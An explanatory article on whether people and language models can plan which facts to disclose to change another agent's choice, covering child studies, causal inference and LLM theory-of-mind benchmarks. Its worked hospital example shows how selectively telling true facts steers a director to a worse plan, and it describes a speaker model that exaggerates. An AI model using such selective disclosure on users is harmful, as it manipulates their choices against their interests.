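# Counterfactual planning in language models: can a model reason about what a disclosure would make another agent do?

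## What it means to plan a disclosure

Counterfactual planning, in the study of minds and language, is the work of choosing what to say by considering what each possible remark would lead a listener to believe and then to do. People do it all the time, mostly without noticing. Researchers have lately begun to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, can do it too. (The same phrase names an unrelated proposal for designing safe AI agents, in which a system plans inside a deliberately altered model of the world and then carries out the chosen action in the real one.)

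Suppose a man is selling his flat. He knows four things that a buyer might not: the street is quiet at night, the school round the corner is good, a builder replaced the roof last spring, and the flat upstairs will go on sale next month for less. The buyer is a nurse who works nights, has no children, and has heard from a neighbour that the roof leaks. Neither the school nor the quiet nights are useful to her, and mentioning the quiet nights may make her wonder about noise during the day, when she sleeps. She has not made an offer because she thinks the roof leaks and does not want a repair bill, so telling her that it was replaced last spring may be enough to persuade her to make one. If he told her about the flat upstairs, she would try to buy that one instead.

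Psychologists describe the nurse in terms of belief (what she takes to be true, here that the roof leaks) and desire (what she wants, here to avoid a repair bill). *Theory of mind* is the ability to understand and predict behaviour in terms of beliefs, knowledge and desires. The seller is the *persuader*, who chooses what to reveal, and the nurse is the *target*, whose belief or choice he is trying to change. A *disclosure* is a true statement that gives the target a fact she lacked. Much the same problem also arises outside selling. A doctor with ten minutes to explain a treatment cannot say everything, and what is worth saying depends on what the patient already knows and fears.

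### Watching and predicting

The best-known test of theory of mind does not involve a persuader. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used a puppet play from the psychologists Wimmer and Perner to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. Leslie (2000) later explained that this prediction depends on both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is.

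The child in this test watches Sally and predicts where she will look. Sally cannot hear the child, so nothing the child says will change where she looks. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) object that people mostly use theory of mind while interacting with others, and for more than prediction. They also doubt that a correct answer shows any understanding of how beliefs cause behaviour. Their follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), gives an obvious shortcut, the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A child who had learned that rule would pass without attributing a belief to anyone.

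How much this counts against the test depends on what the test is for. The rule correctly predicts where Sally and many other people will look, and someone who only needs such predictions could often rely on it. It is not enough for someone who wants to change where Sally looks, because it doesn't specify what to tell her.

### Acting on another mind

Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, think that psychology has wrongly emphasized prediction since the concept of theory of mind first appeared. They compare this to treating a theory of cooking as a way to guess what will come out of the kitchen. In their example, Harold buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk north and be disappointed. So far the example matches the Sally case,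 and Grace could make this prediction by thinking about Harold's belief and desire or just by having noticed that he always goes where he last saw the truck.

Now suppose she wants him to find his lunch. Harold uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his use of that door predicts very well where he will end up. But urging him to leave by the south door would not work, because he would still believe the truck was in the north lot and would walk there. Telling him to look out of the south window would work, because he can see the truck from there.

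In the notation of causal statistics, P(south lot | south door) is high, while P(south lot | do(south door)), the probability that Harold goes to the south lot if somebody *makes* him use the door, is low. A causal model supplies probabilities of the "do" kind. Ho and colleagues describe theory of mind as a causal model in which perceptions give rise to beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to cause actions. Planning means running the model on several possible interventions and picking the one with the highest expected value. *Planning theory of mind* means using a causal understanding of another agent's mind to choose actions that change what that agent believes or does.

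In a harder version, Grace must also keep an officemate, Luke, from finding out where the truck is. She announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he goes. Grace chooses the remark because she predicts that, given what each man believes and wants, it will send Harold to the lot but not Luke. The announcement is a lie, so it isn't a disclosure, but her reasoning would be the same if the T-shirts were real.

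Planning a disclosure takes more work than predicting its effect. To predict, Grace can hold the present situation fixed and run her model forward. To plan, she has to look for an action that would change what happens, keep several candidates and their expected values in mind, and reject those that break a constraint (with Luke listening, she can't tell the plain truth). People often skip this work. Grace may repeat a phrase simply because Harold smiled at it last time, which is a habit and requires no model of Harold. Ho and colleagues leave open how an observer could tell whether someone who successfully influenced another person used theory of mind or habit. The best clue they offer is whether the situation is new. Grace may know from long acquaintance how Harold reacts to an empty parking lot, but she has no past experience of how he reacts to a gorilla.

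Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, found a way to look for the causal model itself. If an action needs both a belief and a desire, causing it takes more work than preventing it. To get Anne to the post office, you must make sure that she believes it is open and that she has something to send. To keep her away, you only need to tell her it is closed or mail the package for her.

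Their participants watched cartoons about animals and snacks. In one, a monkey likes grapes but loves bananas, and there are bananas in a basket. To get him to go to a chair, someone can put grapes on it, which changes his belief about the chair, or take away the bananas, which leaves him wanting grapes, or do both. Participants then chose between a character who always recommended both changes and one who always said a single change was enough. The 80 adults chose both changes 89% of the time when the aim was to start an action and 53% when it was to stop one. Children aged eight to ten showed a similar gap, 94% against 63%. Children aged five to seven showed almost no gap, 78% against 74%.

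That last result is interesting because children begin to pass false-belief tests between four and five, so most of the youngest group could presumably have said where Sally would look. Wu and colleagues point to the extra load. The Sally task involves one belief, one desire and one prediction, whereas here a child must consider the monkey's present state of mind and his state after each of two interventions, and then compare them. But when another 42 five-to-seven-year-olds had only to predict whether a single proposal would work, they still did not expect changing both mental states to start an action more reliably than changing one.

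The design has two weaknesses. Taking away the bananas changes what the monkey believes about bananas as well as what he wants, as Wu and colleagues concede, so the experiment does not cleanly separate belief from desire. Participants also faced no penalty for doing both things, which may be why even adults did both about half the time when one would have been enough.

### Children who choose what to show and say

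The monkey changes his mind because somebody moves the snacks, but other experimenters have had children choose evidence or arguments, which is closer to the seller's problem. In *Controlling the message*, Rhodes, Bonawitz and colleagues (2015) showed 64 children, mostly four- and five-year-olds, a toy whose propeller spun when someone put a block on the toy. Half the children learned that every block worked, and half learned that only red ones did. Each child then picked two of four blocks (a red square, a yellow square, a red circle and a yellow circle) to show a puppet called Daisy, either to teach her the rule or to trick her into believing the other one.

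When all the blocks worked, the children reliably misled Daisy into thinking that only red ones did, by showing her the two red blocks and leaving out the yellow. This took no false demonstration. When only the red blocks worked, convincing Daisy that all of them did would have required a false demonstration, and the children did no better than chance. So preschoolers can apparently deceive by choosing which truths to show before they can, or will, deceive by presenting falsehoods.

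The children may have done less mind-reading than their choices suggest. "Only red blocks" is a rule that names the blocks to pick, so a child could match the word to the colour without thinking about Daisy. The experimenters also asked half the children whether Daisy would now understand the toy or make mistakes, and those who had picked the best pair were no more accurate than the rest. That is odd if they had picked it by working out what she would conclude.

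Daisy also always started out ignorant, so nobody had to fit the evidence to a particular listener. *Children's developing theory of mind and pedagogical evidence selection*, by Bass, Gopnik and colleagues, kept the truth constant and gave the listener a false belief. Only red blocks activated the toy in the study. An adult saw a red square activate it and said that square blocks make it go. Later the child activated it with a red square and a red circle together, and the adult asked the child to point and explain why that had happened. Pointing to the circle would correct her, but pointing to the square would not. Four-year-olds reliably chose the evidence that contradicted the adult's belief, while three-year-olds did not. In a second experiment, this skill correlated with theory-of-mind scores even after the researchers controlled for age and scores on a test of number understanding.

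The teaching task involves only belief, which helps explain why children succeed at it at four but fail the monkey task at six. In the teaching task, the child can assume that the adult wants to know how the toy works. Wu and colleagues suspect that young children cannot yet imagine a belief and a desire changing together. The problem facing the seller of the flat falls between these two tasks. His disclosure changes only what the nurse believes, but he needs to know what she wants in order to choose it.

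Persuasion studies involve desire as well as belief. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022) describes a 2000 study in which Bartsch and London had children aged four to twelve choose the argument most likely to get a mother to buy a pet or a toy. The right argument depends on the mother's objection. If she thinks birds are noisy, she needs to hear that this one is quiet, and hearing about its feathers won't persuade her. Children who did better on theory-of-mind tasks chose better arguments. *Use of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument* reports a similar result for 253 children aged four to eight. Arguments that addressed the parent's belief became more common with age, and understanding false beliefs predicted their use. In *Nimble negotiators* (2018), Peterson and colleagues used unscripted conversation instead of picture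 stories with 167 children aged three to twelve, some of them deaf or autistic. Informative, high-level arguments increased with age in every group.

The link with belief does not appear in every study, though. Barajas and colleagues had 143 children argue for the last slice of a birthday cake, and only the tasks about other people's emotions, not those about beliefs, predicted how well they argued. A more general worry is that the scoring partly builds in such correlations. In the cake study, an argument earned more points for addressing the listener's side and for mentioning a mental state, so a child who talks readily about minds scores well on both the tasks and the argument. The score did not depend on whether the argument would have got the child the cake.

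### Language models as persuaders

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating that prediction, and further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. A reasoning model is a language model that has also been trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, is an early example, and much stronger models have followed. Moore and colleagues, who mainly studied o1-preview in their 2025 experiments, liken the extra text to a much larger working memory. The model can use it to consider several disclosures before making one.

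The difference between prediction and planning matters for language models because they are first trained to predict text. They may still be able to plan. Their training text contains countless conversations in which one person says something and another reacts, so it holds plenty of evidence about the effects of remarks. A model may have learned something like a causal theory of people because such a theory helps with prediction. Or it may have learned a huge number of regularities that work well enough with familiar listeners. We can't tell which from correct answers about Sally, since either would produce them.

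Success at ordinary persuasion doesn't show that a model can plan a disclosure either. In an example from the 2026 paper by Moore and colleagues, someone who wants a friend to adopt a vegan diet should first find out whether the friend cares about animals, the environment or time spent cooking, and argue accordingly. But a persuader with a good stock speech on veganism might win over quite a few friends without asking them anything. A test of planning needs targets whose knowledge and wishes vary between games, and who change their choice only when the persuader reveals the right facts for that target.

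## How to work out which facts to reveal

If the target is simple enough, choosing what to disclose takes only arithmetic. Suppose a hospital is replacing its records system, and the director must pick one of three plans, A, B or C. Each plan may raise, lower or have no effect on staff speed, patient safety and public trust in the hospital. The manager who briefs her wants plan A because his own department would run it. He knows every effect of every plan, but she knows only some of them. He won't lie to her, so he can change her mind only by choosing which of the missing facts to tell her.

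These are the true effects, with an asterisk on the four that the director doesn't know about:

| Plan | Speed | Safety | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1* | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1* | +1* | 0 |
| C | +1 | 0 | −1* |

A *value function* is the set of numbers that say how much an agent likes or dislikes each feature of an option. The director likes speed, safety and trust equally, so hers gives +1 to each. She multiplies each effect by its value, adds up the results for each plan, and picks the plan with the highest score. An effect she hasn't heard about counts as 0. (MindGames, the persuasion game that Moore and colleagues gave to people and language models, has the same structure.)

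Before the briefing, she scores A and B at 0 and C at 1, because she knows that C would speed up the work, so she is about to choose C. If she knew everything, she would score A at 1, B at 2 and C at 0, and would choose B. The manager doesn't want her to choose either C or B.

### The calculation

The manager first estimates what the director knows and what she values. We assume for now that both estimates are exactly right. He then takes a set of facts he could tell her, adds it to what she knows, and recalculates her scores to see what she would choose. He repeats this for every possible set, including the empty one, and keeps the sets that would lead her to choose A.

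In symbols, let e(p, i) be the effect of plan p on attribute i, let v(i) be the value the target puts on that attribute, and let K be the set of facts she knows. Her score for a plan is

S(p; K) = Σ v(i) · e(p, i),

where the sum runs over the attributes for which she knows the plan's effect. Let H be the set of true facts she lacks, and D any set of facts taken from H. Once she has heard D, she knows K ∪ D, which is everything in K together with everything in D. The disclosures that work are

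W = { D ⊆ H : S(A; K ∪ D) > S(p; K ∪ D) for every other plan p }.

A tie doesn't count as a success here, because targets can break ties in different ways. The target in MindGames chooses whichever of the tied options it preferred first.

Only K changes in this formula. The manager doesn't try to change what the director cares about, and people may see changing someone's beliefs as a weaker kind of influence than changing their desires. In the cartoon experiment by Wu and colleagues, adults sometimes had to stop an animal from doing something, and could either make one change or insist on two. They insisted on two 64% of the time when the single change on offer was to the animal's belief, compared with 42% when it was to the animal's desire.

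### Sixteen things the manager could say

With four missing facts, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible disclosures. This director adds 1 to B's score for each of the two facts about B, so they are interchangeable and a table with twelve cells covers all sixteen disclosures. Each cell lists the scores of A, B and C in that order, then her choice. Each cell in the middle column covers two disclosures.

| What he tells her about A and C | Nothing about B | One fact about B | Both facts about B |
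|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 1: C | 0, 1, 1: B and C tie | 0, 2, 1: B |
| A's speed | 1, 0, 1: A and C tie | 1, 1, 1: all tie | 1, 2, 1: B |
| C's trust | 0, 0, 0: all tie | 0, 1, 0: B | 0, 2, 0: B |
| A's speed and C's trust | 1, 0, 0: A | 1, 1, 0: A and B tie | 1, 2, 0: B |

A is strictly better than the other options in only one cell, where the manager reveals only that A would speed up the work and that C would reduce public trust in the hospital.

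Praising A only ties it with C. He has just one good thing to say about A that she doesn't already know, and it raises A from 0 to 1, where C already is for the same reason. To break the tie, he also has to criticise C. Criticising C without praising A doesn't work either, because it leaves all three plans at 0.

Telling her everything raises A and lowers C, but it also raises B to 2. If there were no plan B, full disclosure would have worked. Moore and colleagues say they included at least three options in every game because, with two, a persuader could win by revealing all it knew. In these games, an extra fact can cancel the effect of the others. The adults who insisted on two changes in the cartoon experiment didn't face that risk, because a second change could only help.

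The director ends up with a plan that is worse for her than B, although everything she heard was true. The calculation allows this because it takes the manager's preferred option as an input. A manager who wanted the director to choose what she would choose with full information would enter B instead of A. That manager would have a much easier job, because six of the sixteen disclosures put B strictly ahead, including the one that tells her everything.

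### A shortcut, and when it fails

The manager doesn't need to check all sixteen possible disclosures, because in this example a fact about A changes only A's score, and a fact about a rival plan changes only that rival's score. He can take the facts one at a time, tell the director each one that makes A look better or a rival look worse to her, and withhold the rest. No other disclosure gives A a bigger lead over either rival, so if any disclosure would lead her to choose A, this one would.

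The shortcut has two consequences for tests of planning. First, the manager could follow the rule knowing only what the director values, because telling her something she already knows changes nothing. In their 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues write that a persuader must ask about both her knowledge and her values before it can tell which facts to disclose, which is slightly too strong for a target this literal. Asking what she knows would spare the manager some unnecessary disclosures and might show him that his case was hopeless, but it wouldn't change which facts were worth telling. Second, a persuader that follows the rule never has to imagine the director choosing anything, because it only has to match each fact against her likes and dislikes.

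The rule fails when facts affect one another. In the earlier example of the man selling his flat, telling the nurse that the street was quiet at night might have made her wonder about noise during the day. If the director heard that A was fast and concluded that all modern systems were fast, the remark would also raise her opinion of B. The rule also fails if she will only consider plans that improve both speed and safety, or if the manager has time to tell her only one thing. He then has to compare sets of facts, and the number of sets doubles with each fact he could add, reaching 1,024 with ten facts and more than a million with twenty.

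Ho and colleagues think that people choose what to say without considering every possible remark. In their account, people first recall a few remarks that have often been useful, then discard those that don't suit the occasion. Breaking the goal into smaller ones also helps. The manager could aim to get A above 0, then to get C below A, while keeping B where it is.

A rough description of the other person also makes the search easier. "Harold wants Lebanese food" leaves out how much he wants it and whether he likes the cooking or the service, but Grace can still see from it that feeding him pizza and telling him the food truck is poisoned would have much the same effect on where he goes. The +1 for safety is equally rough, since it doesn't record whether the director is thinking of her patients or of lawsuits. The manager doesn't need to know that to choose among these four facts.

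### Targets who waver

The director always acts on a one-point lead, which real listeners may not do. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) uses a probabilistic rule, in which the listener chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected score). A larger β makes the listener pick the best option more reliably. The paper's game reverses the hospital problem. The listener sees the options, which are coloured shapes, but doesn't know what each colour and shape is worth, and the speaker sends a message such as "blue is worth −2". A literal listener adopts the stated value and chooses accordingly.

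With β = 3, the value they used for their listener, the director has about a 5% chance of choosing A before the briefing. Hearing about A's speed raises the chance to 49%, and hearing about C's trust as well raises it to 91%. Hearing everything returns it to 5%. So praising A alone helps considerably with a director who wavers, but falls well short of the best disclosure. No set of facts makes such a director certain to choose A, so the manager looks for the set that makes A most probable.

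Sumers and colleagues also compared a speaker who wants the listener's beliefs to be accurate, as many models of conversation assume, with one who wants the listener to choose the best option. In a simulation covering 84 sets of three options, the listener chose the best option half the time when advised by the first speaker and 77% of the time when advised by the second. The first speaker had no reason to prefer one true message to another, because each removed the same amount of uncertainty, whether or not it was relevant to the choice.

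That second speaker told the truth in only a third of its messages. It exaggerated a feature's value whenever doing so made the listener more likely to choose correctly. The manager can't do this, because the formula lets him use only true facts. But the simulation shows how strong the incentive to exaggerate is when a speaker judges remarks purely by what they make a listener do, even if the speaker's only goal is to benefit the listener.

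### When the target's wishes are unknown

Now suppose the manager knows which facts the director lacks, but not what she values. She may like, dislike or be indifferent to each of the three attributes, which makes 3³ = 27 possible value functions. The two facts that worked before put A strictly ahead under only three of these. She must like speed for A to gain from being fast, and she must like trust for C to lose from damaging it. Her opinion of safety makes no difference, because she would not know of any effect a plan has on safety. If all 27 are equally likely, the disclosure has a one in nine chance of putting A strictly ahead.

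The manager can extend the formula by averaging over the possibilities. For each D, he adds up the probabilities of the value functions for which D puts A ahead, and he picks the D with the largest total:

choose D to maximise Σ P(v) · [D puts A ahead for v],

where the bracket is 1 if D works for that value function and 0 if it doesn't.

When the director's values are unknown, the best disclosure is the single fact that B would speed up the work. It succeeds for all nine value functions in which the director dislikes speed, because she then sees a drawback in B and in C but doesn't know that A has the same one. No other disclosure succeeds for more than six value functions.

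If she is the director from the original example, who likes everything, this bet is a mistake. It raises B to 1, and A can never get above 1, so A can at best tie with B. Opening with B's effect on safety has the same result. The manager can't take back either fact, because K only grows. If he tells her both, B is at 2 and nothing he adds can change her choice. Moore and colleagues call this a "sink state", in which the target has heard so much that its choice no longer changes.

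Asking a question, by contrast, adds nothing to what she knows about the plans. Suppose he begins with an *elicitation question*, one that asks the target what it knows or wants, and asks how she feels about speed. What he should say next depends on her answer:

| Her answer about speed | Best disclosure | Value functions for which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it | B's speed | 9 of 9 |
| Is indifferent | B's safety and C's trust | 1 of 9 |
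| Likes it | A's speed and C's trust | 3 of 9 |

That makes 13 successes out of 27, compared with 9 for the best blind bet, so the question improves his chances by about 15 percentage points. He needs no other question, because no disclosure puts A strictly ahead for the other 14 value functions, and he couldn't do better than 13 even if he knew her value function.

A question helps the manager choose only if at least one possible answer would change what he says next. Asking about safety alone or trust alone would not have helped, because revealing B's speed would still have been as good a choice as any other, whatever she answered. The manager can stop asking when no remaining question could change what he says. Moore and colleagues (2026) count the judgement that one knows enough to act as part of the skill they are testing.

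These figures assume that all 27 value functions are equally likely, but few hospital directors want less safety. The question would be worth less if the manager were already fairly sure that the director liked speed, or if asking had a drawback, such as using up his time with her or making her wonder why he wanted to know.

### Reading wishes from choices

Sometimes the manager can learn what he needs without asking. If the director mentions that she is leaning towards C, he can work out that she likes speed, because C's speed is the only nonzero effect she knows about. This cuts the 27 value functions to nine and raises the chance that his original two facts will work from one in nine to one in three.

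Researchers call this inverse planning, because it runs a model of choice backwards. In the forward direction, beliefs and desires give the probability of an action. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(beliefs, desires) × P(action | beliefs, desires).

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) automated the whole procedure in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. In one test, a student walks across a campus looking for lunch and can't see every food truck from where he is. The system has to judge from his path both what he believes about the trucks and which food he wants. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes a small formal model of the student and the campus, and a separate program uses it to do the Bayesian calculation.

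Its answers matched people's judgements more closely than those of language models that answered directly, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The match was worse when Gemini had to draw the conclusions from the formal model it had written. So at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash, describing a mind and calculating with the description were separate abilities. However, these results only measure agreement with people, whose guesses about what someone wants can be wrong, and a persuader needs to know what the target really wants.

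Inverse planning also gets harder when beliefs and desires are both unknown, because different combinations can produce the same choice. Suppose the director doesn't care about speed but wants the public to trust the hospital less, which is one of the 27 possible value functions. If she already knew about C's effect on trust, she would also choose C. Telling her about that effect would then change nothing, because it is already the reason for her choice. If the manager knows only that she is unaware of four of the nine effects, there are 126 possible sets of four. With 27 possible value functions for each set, he has 3,402 combinations of beliefs and desires to consider.

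He could also tell her one fact and watch how she reacts. That would teach him something about her, but he couldn't take the fact back if he later wished he had kept it to himself.

### What would happen, and what would have happened

Moore and colleagues call this kind of reasoning counterfactual planning. The name fits everyday English, but "counterfactual" has a narrower meaning in the study of causation. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest is association, P(y | x), which covers what we can infer from seeing Harold use the south door. The next is intervention, P(y | do(x), z), which covers what would happen if we made him use it, where z is any further observation. The highest is the counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that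 y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened instead. "Will aspirin cure my headache?" is a question about an intervention, while "Was it the aspirin that cured it?" is a counterfactual question.

Before the briefing, the manager's questions all belong to the middle level, because he wants to know what the director would choose if he told her certain facts. Suppose he knows which facts she lacks and that she is leaning towards C, but nothing else about her values. There is then a one in three chance that she will choose A if he tells her about A's speed and C's trust.

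Suppose he tells her everything instead, and she now ranks B strictly first. He then wonders whether she would have chosen A if he had told her only those two facts. The chance is no longer one in three, because he has learned something about her values from her ranking. She can rank B strictly first only if she likes safety and doesn't dislike trust. Two of the nine value functions fit that description, and she would have chosen A under one of them, so the chance is now one in two. To answer the counterfactual question, he applies what he learned from the real conversation to an imagined one. If he had known her values all along, his answer would have been the same before and after the conversation.

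*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which the levels produce very different answers. In an imaginary population, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. If everybody had to take it, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The figures differ because doctors give the drug to patients with a certain symptom. Most of those patients have a natural resistance to the disease and do well on the drug, but it harms other patients. A counterfactual question is about particular patients, such as those who went without the drug and died. About 2% of them would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment could check that figure directly, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug. Similarly, the manager can't brief the same director again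 as though she had never heard about B.

The difference between association and intervention matters for anyone who learns persuasion from records of past conversations. If managers mostly talk about safety to directors who already care about it, the records will make such talk seem more effective than it would be with a director picked at random. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observations alone almost never determine what an intervention would do. Pearl concluded in 2018 that learning machines, which he saw as working almost entirely from statistical data, could not reason about interventions they had never encountered. That is less clearly true of a language model, because its training text includes many remarks and the reactions to them. But the speakers chose what to say to whom, so the text has the same bias.

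The "do" in the manager's question changes what he says and leaves the plans as they are. *Info Intervention* (2019) builds a version of Pearl's three levels around the information somebody receives. Its counterfactual example is what would have happened if I had told a company that I was 32, when I am really 22. This question makes sense even where an intervention on age itself would not, because people can change what they say about their age but not the age itself.

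The use of "counterfactual" to cover planning is understandable. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the same scheme, at one point phrases the typical counterfactual question as "What if I were to act differently", which sounds like a question about the future. The looser use does little harm because, as Pearl points out, a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional ones. The reverse doesn't hold. A persuader can plan a disclosure with interventional answers alone, so a test of such planning doesn't show whether it could also answer counterfactual questions, which are harder.

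Strict counterfactuals become useful once the conversation is over. The manager needs them to learn from a failed briefing before he meets the next director. The director may need one too. Suppose he tells her only the two facts that favour A, she chooses A, and a year later she finds out what B would have done for her patients. She could complain that she would have chosen B but for the manager's silence. Pearl notes that civil courts often apply this kind of test, asking whether an injury would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. The table of sixteen disclosures supports her claim.

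## Answering questions about beliefs and producing a belief

The hospital manager started from the choice he wanted and looked for facts that would lead the director to make it. A belief test works in reverse, describing what happened and who saw it, then asking for one mental state, such as where Sally thinks the marble is.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) uses an example that works both for asking about a belief and for producing one. You carry a laptop into the break room while Olivia is there. She goes to the cafeteria, and you then take the laptop to reception. Olivia thinks the laptop is still in the break room, because she last saw it there.

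The story can be turned into a task in which Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, the laptop must end up in reception, and Olivia must believe that the laptop is in the break room. The laptop doesn't end up in the break room, so you have to work out that it must go to the break room first, while she is watching, and that she must leave before you move it to reception.

A situation s includes who has seen what, and b(s) is the set of beliefs that people hold in it. In a belief question, the model is given s and must report one part of b(s). In a planning task, the model is given conditions on the final s and b(s) and must find a sequence of actions that makes them all true at once. Each belief question has one right answer and can be answered separately, whereas a planning task may have many solutions or none, and an action that meets one condition can undo another.

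Someone who never got a belief question wrong could plan by trial and error, as the manager could with his sixteen disclosures. But 20 possible moves at each step give 3.2 million sequences of five moves, so planning seems to need everything that answering needs, plus a way of searching. The planner has one advantage, which is being free to choose a working sequence that makes everybody's beliefs easy to follow, while someone answering questions has to follow whatever story the tester wrote.

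### Predicting, responding and changing a mind

Moore and colleagues call someone who answers a belief question a spectator, and someone whose own actions affect what happens a participant. They also call the shortcut through the Sally test an *associative* understanding. A *causal* understanding instead traces Sally's search to a belief and a desire. The two distinctions are independent, because a spectator can reason causally about Sally and a participant can act on an association, as Grace does when she repeats a phrase out of habit.

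Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can't separate the two kinds of understanding. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues make this criticism in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They built a test for a coherent causal model linking mental states to behaviour, used it on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and reached the conclusion in their title.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that the inner model matters. They would define an ability by the problem it solves, and they note that reinforcement learning methods with no explicit model of the world can produce the same behaviour as methods that have one. That is true in principle, but a persuader that relies on regularities may fail in an unfamiliar situation, and Ho and colleagues suggested looking for the difference there.

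Riemer and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. *Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict what another agent will do, and they measure it by the distance between the predicted and the actual actions. *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. They measure it by regret, which is the reward a player misses by not playing the best response:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

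where r*ₜ is the reward in round t for the best possible play, rₜ is the reward the player actually got, and the sum runs over all the rounds.

In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly predicted 97% of the partner's moves. A player who acted on those predictions would have averaged about 0.05 points a round below the maximum score. The model averaged 0.97 below it, and a player choosing at random would average 1 below it. The model could predict Rock and still be as likely to play Scissors, which loses to Rock, as Paper, which beats it.

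Telling a model its partner's next move didn't fully solve the problem. When Riemer and colleagues did this with the newer Llama-3 70B, it still missed out on 0.24 points a round. A simple learning program that started without knowing the partner's habits or the payoffs missed out on 0.08. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch between prediction and action the "knowing-doing gap".

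Functional theory of mind still differs from planning a disclosure. A partner who always plays Rock will play it whatever the model does, so the model only has to respond to this behaviour, not change it. The same is true of a game in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), where two copies of a model each receive a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Say one is a baker and the other a beekeeper, and the words are "oven", "hive", "sugar" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "sugar" is the natural choice. If only the baker knows, both should pick "hive", because the beekeeper has no reason to think of ovens. If neither knows, they should ignore their professions and pick "house".

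Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected in nearly every game of the first two kinds, but struggled with the third unless the prompt told it to consider what information the other player had. Most of the other 13 models scored only 20–30% when one player had more information than the other, often because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner was missing. The test used only ten word lists, and a model paired with its own copy can succeed to some extent by working out what it would do in the other's position, which is less useful to a persuader because it usually faces somebody less like itself.

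### How well models answer belief questions

Reasoning models now pass the classic tests almost without error. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four got full marks on stories like Sally's, and only Grok-3-mini lost marks on the version that asks what one character thinks another believes. GPT-5 also got full marks on a set of stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and double bluffs. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found that agents running on GPT-5 formed accurate beliefs at every level of "I think that you think" in its experiment.

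The famous stories probably appear many times in models' training data, so de Haan and colleagues also wrote 14 altered ones, modelled on a set that GPT-3 had failed. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Nothing hides the flower, so Adu should see it when he comes home. Every model scored zero on the two stories of this kind. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. The models did almost as badly when the object was in a transparent container, and only GPT-5 got as much as half marks on those stories.

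De Haan and colleagues suspect that these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. Another possibility, suggested by some older benchmark results that they reprint, is that the models have learned to expect false beliefs. On a reworded set of Sally stories, OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the questions about characters whose beliefs were true. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, showed the opposite pattern, with 39% on false beliefs and 81% on true ones. For the small reasoning model o3-mini, a higher effort setting raised the false-belief score from 63% to almost 100% but cut the true-belief score from 66% to 29%, although the larger o1 showed no such trade-off. A model that always assumed people's beliefs were out of date would pass the Sally test, but when trying to persuade people, it would keep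 telling them things they already knew.

This may also help explain why researchers disagree about whether reasoning helps. Claude scored 10 out of 14 on the altered stories with reasoning on and 7 with it off, and de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model less easily distracted. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than similar models that don't reason, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improved their scores. Fourteen stories are too few to decide whether reasoning helps, and the answer probably depends on how many of a test's questions concern false beliefs.

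### Using a belief that nobody asks about

A belief question identifies which belief matters. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) tested models without that cue. In one story, Owen leaves the room before Nathan moves a suit from the cupboard to a basket, and both men plan to wear it soon. The model has to choose which of them it would most like to help by providing information. The answer is Owen, because Nathan already knows where the suit is. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, answered 93% of the original belief questions correctly but chose the right person only 50% of the time. Guessing would have scored 26%. At least 19 of 20 people agreed on the answer to more than 90% of the items they saw.

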